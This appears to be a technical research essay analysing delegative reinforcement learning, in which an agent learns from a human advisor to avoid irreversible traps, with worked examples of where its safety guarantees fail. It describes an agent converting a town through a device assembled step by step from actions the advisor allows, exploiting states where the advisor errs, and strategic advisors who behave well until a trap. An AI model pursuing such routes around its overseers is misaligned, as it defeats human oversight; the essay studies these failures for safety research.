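This seems to me the most serious gap, and it comes from trusting R when writing down the hypotheses. To close it, the designers have to include a hypothesis in which the advisor declines the action that R ranks highest. Suppose the agent uses the 2017 routine with ε = 0.1, discards hypotheses below 5%, and starts with two equally likely descriptions of its advisor. In the first, the advisor converts 15% of the time, clips 17% and cares 68%. The second describes the real advisor. The agent now delegates, and each round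 without a conversion multiplies the odds of the first description by 0.85. After 19 delegations, its probability falls below 5% and the agent discards it. The agent then chooses between clipping and caring, and the town survives.

An agent that is unsure what conversion does can also act correctly because of a false belief. If one of its hypotheses is that conversion destroys all reward, it treats the advisor's never converting as evidence for that hypothesis. It comes to believe, falsely, that conversion is a trap according to R, and it never discovers the error.

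Rohin Shah summarised the delegative reinforcement learning paper for his weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, and he and Kosoy discussed it in the comments in June 2019. Shah suggested that the main difficulty might be having the right set of hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the agent should ultimately start from something like the universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to simpler ones. Choosing this prior, Kosoy said, should be no harder than for any other highly capable AI. Shah doubted this because he expected many more hypotheses to fit capable behaviour than safe and capable behaviour. Kosoy replied that a system intelligent enough to matter would have to model people anyway, so having to model the advisor as well should not make the task much harder.

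That reply is reasonable about predicting people. An agent with a good model of its advisor would know that the advisor won't convert the town. But the agent can use that knowledge only if its designers let it consider advisors who are not sane by R, and the regret bound does not cover a list of possible advisors that includes them.

Shah also doubted the focus on traps, since an AI system seemed unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. Shah worried more about a system that did so on purpose. Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can be seen as ignorance from a suitable point of view. For example, a hypothesis might predict well until it can trick the agent into something irreversible. The live hypotheses then make different predictions, so the agent delegates and learns from what the advisor does. That works for a deceptive hypothesis, but the agent in the town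 with r = 2 may understand the world perfectly. It would still convert because R rewards conversion, and only the limits of the advisor's support stop it.

### A device that the advisor doesn't recognise

In Shah's most concrete objection, a paperclip-maximising agent builds a complicated gadget, and the advisor doesn't realise that it is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn atoms into paperclips. Shah called this a nearest unblocked strategy, meaning that when people block one harmful plan, a strong optimiser finds the closest one they forgot to block.

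The town can include a device of this kind in place of the convert action. The device has ten parts, and conversion requires someone to add them in the right order and then switch it on. The advisor likes to tinker, and at each step adds the right part with probability 0.1. A wrong part means starting again. The advisor doesn't know what the finished device does, and would switch it on half the time if they found one.

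Adding a part is safe for W, because the device does nothing until somebody switches it on. Starting from scratch, the advisor would add all ten parts without a mistake with probability 10⁻¹⁰. The agent can add them in ten rounds, because each step is in the advisor's support, and switching the device on is also in the advisor's support.

The advisor violates the assumption about W in only one state, which they would rarely have reached on their own. With r = 2 they are also sane by R for any ε below 0.1, so the regret bound applies again and guarantees that, over a long enough horizon, the agent converts the town. If the advisor had understood the device, they would have protected W, and the bound would not have applied.

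Kosoy replied that the advisor won't do anything weird and complicated that they don't understand, so the agent can't do it either. Under that assumption the reply is correct, because the probability of switching on the device is exactly zero and the earlier proof applies. A careful advisor would probably stop well before adding the tenth part to a machine they didn't understand.

I think the assumption is too strong, though. It requires the advisor to notice that they don't understand the device, but somebody who mistakes it for a better paperclip machine will think they do understand it and switch it on. The advisor also has to be right in states that the agent has brought about, and an agent that maximises R has an incentive to bring about states where the advisor is wrong. Leaving things alone isn't always safe either. If the device starts by itself unless somebody presses a button, an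 advisor who won't touch it will let it destroy the town.

The same caution would rule out useful machines that the advisor doesn't understand. To address this, Kosoy proposes that the advisor, and later the agent, write down the reasons for a complicated plan before acting on it, which raises the problem of persuasion.

A commenter under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes a similar danger in quantilization, a method that picks at random from the better part of a range of human-like actions. A slightly lucky imitation of a human may be safe, but too much optimisation produces an unaligned intelligence "picking human-like behaviors that serve its purposes". The commenter reports Kosoy's answer that a different version of delegative reinforcement learning avoids the problem of repeated optimisation by relying on the human to judge expected utility. The agent with the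 ten parts does not have a human to make that judgement.

### Is delegation just cheaper human review?

Shah asked whether delegation makes an agent safer than having a human review all of its actions, or only reduces the work of reviewing. Kosoy said that the current version more or less does the latter, but that one should imagine a rather conservative review.

The proof about W supports this answer. Suppose a reviewer approves a set of actions in each state, and all of them are safe for W. Attainable W is then preserved for the same reason as before, with the approved set replacing the advisor's support, so delegation provides no additional theorem.

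Under delegation, the advisor only has to avoid doing something ruinous, whereas a reviewer has to spot what is wrong with somebody else's plan. People often approve plans they would never have thought of, so the advisor's support is likely to be smaller than the set of plans a reviewer would approve. This is presumably what Kosoy means by "conservative". The ten-part device shows how this difference can disappear when the agent assembles an unfamiliar plan from familiar steps.

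A reviewer of 10,000 rounds has to make 10,000 decisions, while the agent with two levers delegates about five times. Plaut and colleagues treat this reduced need for help as a goal in itself and write that theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward "while becoming self-sufficient" in a high-stakes environment without resets.

When R is wrong, however, self-sufficiency has a drawback that the comparison with less demanding review leaves out. A reviewer who cares about W can approve one round of clipping and reject the next four, but the delegating agent sees the advisor clip once, concludes that clipping is allowed, and never asks again. Reviewing every action would also have saved the town from the agent whose hypotheses were all sane by R, because the reviewer would have seen the proposal to convert and rejected it.

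Kosoy also mentioned a "soft" version, which limits how far the agent's policy may deviate from the advisor's instead of classing each action as legal or illegal. The agent would then do what the advisor would do on their "best day". This was a research direction, not a finished theorem, but a crude version is easy to try. Suppose the agent may at most double the advisor's probability of any action. In the original town, it could clip on no more than 40% of rounds and would have to spend the rest on care. In the town with the device, its chance of adding all ten parts without a mistake would fall from certainty to about one in ten million per attempt.

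In the workshop, where R was supposed to be right and the advisor was merely lazy, the same cap would have limited the agent to working on 40% of rounds. Designers may have to choose the cap without knowing whether to trust R or the advisor's habits.

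## An advisor who accepts what the reward counts as a catastrophe

In the workshop, R was right, and even the lazy advisor wanted the machine to survive. Suppose instead that the advisor would not mind losing it. W gives 1 for resting and 1 on every round after somebody smashes the machine, because then nobody can ask the advisor to work. The advisor rests on 70% of rounds, works on 20% and smashes the machine on 10%. This breaks clause 1 of sanity, because the advisor's support includes an action that leads to a trap under R.

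As before, the agent does not know which of the two levers starts the work and which smashes the machine. It assumes that its advisor is sane, so it delegates until the advisor pulls a lever. That first pull smashes the machine with probability one third. The advisor's action takes effect in the same round that the agent observes it, so the agent learns that it was wrong about the advisor only after the machine is smashed.

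The agent does worse with a more accurate belief about this advisor. If it knows that the advisor sometimes pulls each lever, both levers pass the check under every hypothesis. The agent then pulls whichever lever is best under the hypothesis it drew, without delegating, and destroys the machine with probability one half instead of one third. The check is useful only if the advisor's willingness to take an action is evidence that the action is safe.

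*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers a similar danger in teams. A fixed but unknown group of members sees the team's planned joint action and can replace its own part just before execution. The usual defence, filtering out corrupted messages, fails here because the executed action does the damage. The paper instead models each planned action as having a range of possible outcomes, one for every way the group might interfere, and the team plans against the worst of them. An agent that planned this way in the workshop would never delegate to an advisor who might smash the machine, but it would still have to choose between two levers it cannot tell apart.

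### Adding bad advisors to the list of hypotheses

The agent could also consider hypotheses in which the advisor is bad, and try to learn which kind of advisor it has. The original two-world example shows why this is difficult. One of the actions a and b keeps the agent in the rewarding state s₁, and the other sends it to the trap s₂. Suppose the advisor is either honest and always picks the safe action, or bad and always picks the other one. Suppose also that the agent considers the four resulting cases equally likely.

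| First move | World 1, honest advisor | World 1, bad advisor | World 2, honest advisor | World 2, bad advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a | safe | safe | trap | trap |
| Take b | trap | trap | safe | safe |
| Delegate | safe | trap | safe | trap |

Each move leads to the trap in two of the four cases, so the agent falls in with an average probability of 1/2. Choosing the first move at random averages these rows, so the probability is still 1/2. The agent has no evidence before its first move, so this applies to every algorithm, however well it learns afterwards. The average regret is therefore at least γ/2, the same bound as for an agent with no advisor.

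This is consistent with Kosoy's theorem, which requires the advisor to be sane in every hypothesis, because the advisor is not sane in two of the four cases. The 2019 algorithm cannot run on the full list because when it draws a hypothesis with a bad advisor, it looks for a best action that this advisor would take with probability above ε, and there is none. The 2017 delegation routine can run because it accepts any description of an advisor. Neither a nor b passes its check, so it delegates and falls into the trap in half of the cases.

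The agent would do no better if it could hear the advice before acting. The agent of Plaut and colleagues can do this, since it sees which action the mentor would take before choosing its own. In the four cases, an honest advisor recommends a in the first world and a bad advisor recommends it in the second. After the agent hears "a", these two possibilities are equally likely, so following the advice is as dangerous as defying it.

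### What a small doubt costs

Suppose the agent gives the bad advisor a prior probability w instead of one half, and still considers the two worlds equally likely whether the advisor is good or bad. Delegating leads to the trap with probability w, and acting alone leads there with probability 1/2, so the agent should delegate whenever w is below 1/2. If w is 5%, delegating is the best first move, but it still carries a 5% risk of catastrophe.

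The regret from this doubt is wγ, which approaches w as the horizon grows. Designers can reduce the risk of discarding the true hypothesis by lowering the threshold η, but they can't choose w, because it depends on how well they know the advisor.

An indifferent advisor does less damage than a hostile one. If the doubtful advisor would choose between a and b by tossing a coin, delegating leads to the trap with probability w/2. Even an agent certain that it had such an advisor would do no worse by delegating than by guessing. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports a similar contrast in experiments with posterior-sampling agents that learn from an expert's data. With some probability, the expert's data came from an optimal action. Otherwise, a "mistaken" expert chose at random among the other actions, while an "adversarial" expert chose an action that would be optimal in a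 different world. At worst, the mistaken expert's data did not help. When the adversarial expert's data rarely came from an optimal action, the agent had higher regret than one with no expert, because the data led it to believe in the wrong world.

If the agent can hear the advice before acting, a reliably bad advisor becomes useful again. The risk is then the smaller of w and 1−w, because an agent that is 95% sure its advisor is bad can do the opposite of what it hears. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a method that learns how far to trust each of several experts. It can give an expert negative trust, which inverts that expert's preferences. With three reliable experts and one who always reported the reverse of the truth, the method learned strongly negative trust in the fourth. When the fourth expert reversed the truth only 25% or 50% of the time, the learned trust was near zero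 or mildly positive, so the method gave that expert less weight without inverting the preferences. Advice from someone who lies only beside a trap would be even harder to invert, because nearly all of it is truthful.

A more ambitious aim is to profit fully from good advice and be protected when the advice is bad. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that no algorithm can do both across all repeated games and all opponents who learn. Such an algorithm would have to come close to the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy to which the opponent then responds, whenever the advice is accurate enough, and guarantee no regret whenever it is not. These games have no traps, so the conflict between using advice and guarding against it can arise without irreversibility.

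The calculations for the two worlds assume that the agent must act at once and that it has no other evidence about the world or the advisor. In practice an agent might be able to wait, or might know something about its advisor's past behaviour.

### An advisor who behaves well until it matters

Suppose the agent and its advisor work on recoverable tasks for a long time before they reach the two levers. The agent splits its 5% doubt between two kinds of bad advisor. It gives 4% to a careless one, who spoils one recoverable task in ten, and 1% to a strategic one, who does every recoverable task perfectly and then pulls the wrong lever. After 50 perfect tasks, the agent can almost rule out the careless advisor, who had only about a 0.5% chance of producing that record. But the strategic advisor was just as likely to produce it as an honest one. The agent's doubt therefore falls to about 1% and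 stays there, however many more perfect tasks it sees.

Without any scheming, an advisor might look after the machine carefully while it is under warranty and stop caring about it afterwards. Kosoy's model allows such an advisor as long as the state records whether the machine is under warranty. The advisor's good behaviour in one state implies nothing about its behaviour in another unless the hypotheses connect the two.

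An advisor who does plan ahead has a reason to delay a betrayal until there is a chance to lead the agent into a trap. If the advisor spoils a recoverable task, the agent can learn from it and stop delegating, so the advisor loses influence. After falling into a trap, the agent learns the same lesson too late to protect anything. A patient advisor loses little by waiting. With a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 100 rounds reduces the value of a permanent gain by less than 10%.

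Research on prediction with expert advice has studied strategic experts. The standard multiplicative weights algorithm gives each expert a weight and reduces it when that expert is wrong. *Toward Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System* (2020) considers one honest and one malicious expert and finds that the algorithm is not robust. When the malicious expert must plan all its lies in advance, a naive one can do almost as much damage as an optimal one. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (2020) lets the malicious expert decide on each round whether to tell the truth, based on everything that has happened so far. It proves that such an expert can cause extra losses, and that an adaptive version of the algorithm is asymptotically optimal for the forecaster. In both models the losses build up over many rounds, which gives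 the forecaster time to adjust the weights, but an advisor near a trap can lead the agent into it with a single lie.

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, study evaluators who are honest in ordinary situations and biased in critical ones. They claim that if an agent learns only from such evaluators, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their intuitive argument resembles the four cases. Suppose three of five evaluators favour a and two favour b. The best action may be a, if the majority is honest, or b, if the minority is. The agent sees the same scores either way, so the argument works as long as the agent does not know whether the majority is honest.

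The printed proof has a gap, however. It compares two situations in which the biased evaluators give the same fixed scores. In one, those scores happen to be true, so all the evaluators agree on average. In the other, the evaluators disagree, so an agent could use the scores to tell the two situations apart.

As a remedy, Ghasemi and Crowley propose occasional audits that reveal whether the agent's latest action was good by the true reward. Their algorithm uses the audits to learn in which situations to trust each evaluator. Apart from a term for the tolerated bias, its regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In their experiments, it recovered the true reward when 80% of the evaluators were adversarial, whereas taking the median score did worse than the naive baseline.

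If a bias appears only in critical situations, only an audit of a critical situation can expose it. If 1% of rounds are critical and the agent audits 1% of rounds at random, it audits a critical round once in 10,000 rounds on average. About 100 critical rounds occur in that time. If each offers a trap, the agent will probably have fallen into one before the first useful audit, and even that audit would come after the action.

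### Several advisors

Following the majority of three advisors reduces the risk considerably if their faults are independent. If each has a 5% chance of being bad, the chance that at least two are bad is about 0.7%. If their faults have a common cause, so that either all three want the machine gone or none does, the risk is still 5%. The agent also has to hear the advice before anybody acts, because under ordinary delegation the advisor who gets the turn can pull the wrong lever without consulting the other two.

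*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* shows how extra advisors can even do harm. At random times, the agent in that paper lets a randomly chosen mentor act for a long stretch. The rate of these handovers falls in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the round number, which is slow enough that every mentor with a positive chance of selection keeps getting control. The agent also hands control to an arbitrary mentor in unfamiliar situations. The safety theorem covers only the agent's own optimising policy, so it does not rule out a catastrophe if one mentor out of ten is willing to cause it. The paper acknowledges that the agent's safety depends on the mentors never causing a bad event, even in situations that other policies have created. Adding mentors can improve the agent's performance, but it makes the agent less safe if a new mentor is more willing to cause a catastrophe than the existing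 ones.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a method that instead ties risk to the safest members of a group. It combines k generative models, of which the designers believe at least s to be safe:

1. It picks a model at random and draws a candidate output from it.
2. It takes the probabilities that the k models assign to this candidate and averages the s smallest.
3. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to this average divided by the average over all k models.
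4. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it abstains. (Here R is a number of attempts, not the reward function.)

In the two-lever example with three advisors and s = 2, two advisors always choose the safe lever and the third always chooses the dangerous one. The two smallest probabilities for the dangerous lever are both zero, so the method never accepts it. The method accepts the safe lever with probability 3/4 whenever an advisor proposes it, so each attempt has a one-half chance of ending with the safe lever accepted. After ten attempts, the method abstains with a probability of about 0.1%.

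The method also limits the risk when the safe advisors are imperfect. On each attempt, the probability of producing a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities the advisors give it, which can't exceed the average over any s advisors. The total risk is therefore at most the number of attempts times the average risk of the s safest advisors. If two advisors each choose a ruinous action with a probability of one in a million, ten attempts carry a risk of at most one in 100,000, whatever the third advisor does. But if two of the three advisors always choose the dangerous lever, the method accepts that lever and rejects the safe one. The method also requires the exact probability each advisor gives each action, which is available for a generative model but rarely for a person.

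Advisors with different goals can sometimes be useful even if none of them is trustworthy. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies a user who consults several AI systems, each misaligned in its own way. If the user's utility function is close to some weighted average of theirs, competition between the systems can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would. This condition can fail when all the advisors accept the same catastrophe. If each of them values losing the machine at least as highly as keeping it, so does every weighted average of their utilities. R assigns a higher value to keeping the machine, so it may be far from all of those averages.

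### A safe default and outside knowledge

An agent that can wait has an alternative to trusting its advisor. In the two worlds, this could be a third action, resting, which earns 0.4 a round and keeps the agent in s₁. With a 5% doubt about the advisor, delegating has an expected long-run reward of 0.95, so an agent that minimises expected regret will still delegate. It would never rest, however large w was, because even guessing between a and b has an expected reward of about 0.5. To stop the agent from taking a 5% risk, the designers have to set a separate limit on the probability of catastrophe and require the agent to rest when delegating would exceed that limit.

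Resting becomes more attractive under R if better evidence may arrive later. Suppose that each round has a 1% chance that an inspector the agent has good reason to trust will reveal which action is safe. With γ = 0.999, waiting for the inspector loses about 0.054 in expected reward, roughly the same as the 0.05 lost by delegating at once. With γ = 0.9999, waiting loses only 0.006, while delegating still loses 0.05. A reliable source of evidence and a safe default together restore a guarantee that improves with the horizon, even though the advisor may be hostile.

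The default has to be safe for as long as the agent relies on it. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, one of Kosoy's follow-up posts, describes environments where a latent catastrophe strikes at a certain rate, so every delay risks permanent loss. If that risk is 0.1% per round, waiting for the inspector has about a 9% chance of ending in catastrophe, and delegating at once would be safer.

An agent can also consult three advisors, follow them only when all three agree, and otherwise rest as a safe default. It then takes a ruinous action only if all three are bad. If each advisor independently has a 5% chance of being bad, the probability of this is one in 8,000. However, the chance that they disagree is about 14%, and a single bad advisor is enough to keep the agent resting forever.

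The designers' knowledge of the environment can reduce the need for an advisor. If they are 97% sure that the agent is in the first world, it should take a, which carries a 3% risk, compared with 5% for delegating. They can also forbid actions they know to be ruinous and block the advisor from taking them. If a list of forbidden actions covered nine of ten ruinous ones, an indifferent advisor who was equally likely to choose any of the ten would cause a tenth as many disasters, but a hostile advisor would choose the one the designers missed. Some of the formal work that Plaut and colleagues review assumes a complete list.

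The agent can also use a known trap to test the advisor. It asks for advice beside the trap, without letting the advisor act, and checks whether the advisor recommends the ruinous action. This would immediately catch an advisor who always picks the trap, but a strategic advisor would pass if they could work out which traps the agent already knows about.

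## An advisor who rarely takes a dangerous action

An advisor can be dangerous to learn from even if it doesn't want a catastrophe. Suppose the machine in the workshop has two speeds. Action a runs it slowly, for a reward of 0.6 under R, and action b runs it fast, for a reward of 1. Each use of b has a one-in-1,000 chance of wrecking the machine, after which R is 0 forever. The advisor doesn't want to lose the machine either, but it sometimes likes to finish early and chooses b on 1% of rounds.

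Over 1,000 rounds, the advisor uses b about ten times and has about a 1% chance of wrecking the machine. An agent that used b on every round would have about a 63% chance.

Judged by R, always running fast (action b) is a mistake if the horizon is long enough. With γ = 0.999, always choosing a is worth 0.6 and always choosing b is worth about 0.5. With γ = 0.9999, always choosing b is worth only about 0.09. Each use of b lowers the expected attainable R by a thousandth, so b lies outside A₀ and the advisor slightly violates clause 1 of sanity.

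### How the agent magnifies the risk

Suppose the agent assumes that its advisor is sane and starts with two equally likely hypotheses. In one, b is harmless and the advisor chooses it on 1% of rounds. In the other, b can wreck the machine, so a sane advisor never chooses it. In fact, b can wreck the machine and the advisor sometimes chooses it anyway. The agent's hypotheses don't include this case because such an advisor isn't sane.

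The agent delegates when it wants to try b, and it takes 100 delegations on average before the advisor chooses b. When the advisor does, the agent assigns probability zero to the hypothesis that b is dangerous, however strongly it believed that hypothesis before. From the next block on, the agent runs the machine fast on every round. Rounds without an accident are consistent with its new belief, so it gets no evidence against that belief until the machine is wrecked.

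The agent might also escape by luck. With a discarding threshold of 1%, it drops the hypothesis that b is harmless if the advisor chooses a about 457 times in a row, which has only about a 1% chance of happening.

The agent takes b 100 times as often as the advisor does. Over a short period, this multiplies the risk by almost as much. Over 100 rounds, the risk is 0.1% with the advisor acting alone and 9.5% with the agent. In general, if an advisor takes a dangerous action on a fraction p of rounds, the agent can multiply the risk by up to 1/p. An advisor who took the action less often would be safer alone, but an agent that took it on every round would be just as dangerous as before.

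If the advisor ran the machine fast only for urgent orders, and the state showed which orders were urgent, the agent's risk would stay at the advisor's 1%. The agent goes wrong when the state leaves out the reason for the advisor's restraint, as with wear on the machine, or when the advisor accepts an occasional risk but not a constant one.

### A trap with a probability of one in a billion

This weakness came up in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post about a paper on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act as a human demonstrator would. One of the paper's authors asked Kosoy whether the delegative reinforcement learning algorithm sets no limit on the probability that the agent falls into a trap if the advisor falls into it with probability one in a billion. Kosoy confirmed this, because the proof assumes that the advisor takes unsafe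 actions with probability exactly zero.

Kosoy added that it would be straightforward to let the advisor take unsafe actions with some probability δ, provided δ is far smaller than ε, the minimum probability of a best action. Kosoy had worked out the details only for δ = 0. The agent would then need a cut-off between δ and ε, and would not treat an action as safe just because the advisor takes it less often than the cut-off. In the workshop, a cut-off of 2% would stop the agent from using b. But it would also stop an agent from learning to work if its advisor, like the earlier one, works on only one round in 500. The designers therefore have to know in advance how often the advisor makes dangerous choices and how rarely the advisor makes useful ones.

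The questioner wanted a different guarantee, one that limits the ratio of the agent's probability of an unsafe action to the advisor's without telling the agent any of these rates. Kosoy replied that the best regret bound requires knowing δ and ε. Designers who don't know them can let the assumed values shrink at a suitable rate as the horizon grows, but then they know only that regret eventually vanishes and have no figure for any particular horizon. Kosoy said the delegative agent needs stronger assumptions than an imitator because it has to do nearly as well as possible even though its advisor doesn't, while an imitator only has to match its demonstrator.

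Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that works as follows:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by probability, and keeps each model whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and acts with these probabilities.
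3. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it lets the demonstrator act.

Suppose the advisor in the workshop is the demonstrator, and the true model is among those the imitator keeps. The imitator chooses b by itself with probability at most 1%. If it hands over the round with probability θ, the demonstrator adds at most θ × 1%. The total never exceeds 2%, so the risk over 1,000 rounds stays below 2%. By the same calculation, an action that the demonstrator takes with probability one in a billion has a probability of at most two in a billion per round.

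Cohen and colleagues prove a more general bound for events that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. They also prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. The designers don't have to guess the rate of each trap, but they have to guess the prior probability of the true model, because α should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than that probability.

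In their small simulation, an imitator copies a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client quits when there is strong evidence that the recommendations no longer match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the employee to choose from. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. This is encouraging, but the models it could choose from included the true model of the employee.

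The imitator in the workshop pays for its safety by earning about as much as the advisor, 0.604 a round.

### Allowing a leak until the danger is over

Kosoy had already relaxed the advisor condition for a different reason in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (November 2017). When every delay risks a catastrophe, an advisor who satisfies clause 1 must know the best way to prevent it. A theorem that assumes such an advisor can't cover an agent that handles dangers its advisor could not handle alone.

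The post divides states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is impending, safe ones, where that danger is over, and corrupt ones. A mitigation policy never moves from a dangerous state to a corrupt one, and never leaves the safe states once it reaches them. Kosoy calls a mitigation policy proper if it is also certain to reach a safe state eventually. Its expected mitigation time τ̄ is the average number of rounds this takes.

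The new condition compares the real advisor and the real world with idealised versions of both. On each round in a dangerous state, the world may depart from its idealised version with probability δ, and so may the advisor. These departures are the leak. (In the 2017 delegation routine, δ was the discarding threshold.) In safe states, the real and idealised versions are the same. The real advisor is "locally (ε, δ)-sane" if idealised versions exist for which:

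1. some deterministic policy is optimal by R in the real world and is a proper mitigation policy in the idealised one;
2. the idealised advisor follows a mitigation policy and never gives up any of the long-run value that the optimal policy could still collect in safe states;
3. in every dangerous or safe state, the idealised advisor takes the optimal policy's action with probability above ε.

Suppose somebody can fit the workshop machine with a guard that makes it harmless to run fast. Fitting the guard takes 20 rounds, which earn nothing. The states before it is in place are dangerous, and b's one-in-1,000 failures are the leak. An agent that learns from its advisor to fit the guard gives up at most 0.02 of its utility when γ = 0.999, and can then run the machine fast forever. Even if it first ran the machine fast for 20 rounds, its risk would be only about 2%. Fitting the guard shortens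 the time at risk but doesn't change the leak rate during that time. Without a guard or another way out of danger, no proper mitigation policy would exist and the theorem would not apply.

Kosoy's regret bound is of the order of

max(δ/(1−γ), 1) · (τ̄(1−γ))^(1/4) + τ̄δ.

The proof first considers a delegating agent in the idealised worlds, where nothing leaks, and shows that its regret there is at most of the order of (τ̄(1−γ))^(1/4). It then considers a version of the problem in which safe states give more reward than dangerous ones. An agent with low regret in that version can spend at most on the order of τ̄ + (τ̄(1−γ))^(1/4)/(1−γ) rounds in dangerous states. Multiplying this number by δ bounds the chance of a leak, and the proof assumes that, in the worst case, any leak ruins everything.

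The agent in the proof is therefore no better than before at interpreting a leak. If it saw the advisor do something dangerous, it might discard the true hypothesis, as it did with b. The theorem shows only that a leak is unlikely before the agent reaches safety.

The most interesting case is when δ is much larger than 1−γ, so anyone who never ended the danger would almost certainly meet a catastrophe within the horizon. If mitigation is also quick compared with the horizon, the bound is on the order of δ · τ̄^(1/4) · (1−γ)^(−3/4). For a fixed leak, this gets worse as the horizon grows. If the horizon is 10,000 times longer, the leak has to be 1,000 times smaller to keep the same bound.

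### An agent that succeeds where its advisor fails

Example 1 in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* is essentially a combination lock. The danger ends when the correct string of n binary digits is entered and confirmed. Two of the three actions, 0 and 1, add a digit, and the third deletes the last one. Once n digits have been entered, pressing 0 or 1 confirms the string, and confirming a wrong string causes the catastrophe. Each round spent entering or deleting digits also has a probability δ of causing the catastrophe. R is 1 until the catastrophe and 0 afterwards.

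The advisor presses keys at random until the string is complete. They recognise the right string when they see it, and confirm it with probability ε. They confirm a wrong one only with probability δ, and otherwise delete a digit.

Kosoy lets the horizon grow like n⁶ and the leak shrink like n⁻⁵. The bounds on the agent's regret and on its probability of catastrophe are then both of order n^(−1/4), so the agent succeeds with probability approaching 1. The advisor alone needs on the order of 2ⁿ rounds to find the string, which grows so much faster than n⁵ that the advisor fails with probability approaching 1.

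Suppose n = 30 and the leak is exactly n⁻⁵, or one in 24.3 million per round. There are over a billion possible strings, and the advisor's chance of finding the right one in time is at most about 1%. Suppose also that an agent has ten candidate strings and ε = 0.1. It can enter each candidate in turn and delegate, re-entering the last digit whenever the advisor deletes it. If the advisor has not confirmed a string after 44 delegations, that string is almost certainly wrong, because the advisor would fail to confirm the right one 44 times in a row less than 1% of the time. Testing all ten strings takes about 1,500 rounds, during which the chance of a catastrophe is less than one in 10,000.

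The theorem guarantees much less than this. Without the unknown constant, the theorem's n^(−1/4) term is 0.43 at n = 30 and falls to 0.1 only at n = 10,000.

The agent also owes much of its success to having few hypotheses. Kosoy keeps their number fixed as n grows, so the agent never has to search all 2ⁿ strings. The advisor can recognize a good plan but can't find one, while the agent has a few plans and doesn't know which is good. Kosoy compares this to Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent, with each string as a plan that the advisor may or may not approve.

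With this repair, the agent loses little reward when the bound is small, because its policy is then close to the best one under R. R and W must still agree on a lot. Once the agent reaches a safe state, the advisor must again never take an action that is ruinous under R. Before that, the advisor must be willing to take the steps that are best under R. If the advisor never helped to fit the guard because it made the machine noisy, condition 3 would fail and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent learns to fit it.

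Kosoy describes the requirement as roughly that there is a way to "rearrange the universe" that the agent can achieve, that the advisor would endorse, and that doesn't destroy much value. The rearrangement may involve creating new agents and destroying the original one. If the original agent is destroyed, its actions no longer have any effect, so the advisor automatically satisfies the condition in safe states. The outcome may still be good, but the only grounds for thinking so are the advisor's endorsement and the accuracy of R.

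### Limiting how far the agent departs from its advisor

Sometimes the agent cannot escape danger and has to keep acting in spite of it. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilization in 2015 for designers who trust a utility function for ordinary choices but not for extreme ones. The designer starts from a baseline, such as the distribution of choices that people usually make. Each choice may have an unknown cost. The designer knows only that the costs are never negative and that their average under the baseline is at most 1.

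If an agent makes some choice k times as often as the baseline does, and the whole cost lies on that choice, the agent's expected cost could be as high as k. To keep the worst case at or below k, the agent must not make any choice more than k times as often as the baseline. The best policy under this limit is to pick at random, according to the baseline, from the top 1/k of choices (the best tenth when k = 10).

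In April 2018, Kosoy extended this to decisions over many rounds. The agent knows how the world works and how the baseline policy σ behaves, but each state may carry an unknown penalty. The average discounted penalty under σ is at most 1, and a number η sets how much the penalty matters relative to R. Write Zπ(s) for the share of discounted time that a policy π spends in state s. Kosoy shows that the worst-case value of π is

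(average R under π) − η · (the largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) over all states s).

The worst-case penalty falls entirely on the state where the agent's time exceeds the baseline's by the largest factor. If the agent visits a state that the baseline never visits, the penalty is unlimited. A policy that maximises this worst-case value is called "quantilal". With ordinary discounting, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, so this caution does not make planning much harder.

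Suppose the agent's model of the workshop leaves out the accidents, so that they count as an unknown penalty on running fast. The advisor is the baseline, and the designers cap the ratio at five. The agent then runs the machine fast on 5% of rounds and has about a 4.9% chance of wrecking it over 1,000 rounds.

| Rounds | Advisor, b on 1% of rounds | Capped agent, b on 5% | Agent that always takes b |
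|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 39.3% | over 99.9% |

The cap keeps the agent's risk to at most five times the advisor's, but the risk still builds up. Over 10,000 rounds, even the advisor has nearly a one-in-ten chance of wrecking the machine.

The capped agent earns 0.62 a round while the machine lasts, barely more than the advisor's 0.604. If running fast had been harmless, the cap would have reduced the agent's reward by 0.38 a round. This loss depends on how often the advisor takes the best action. With the advisor who works on one round in five, a cap of five lets the agent work on every round and lose no reward, but with the advisor who works on one round in 500, the same cap limits the agent to working on 1% of rounds.

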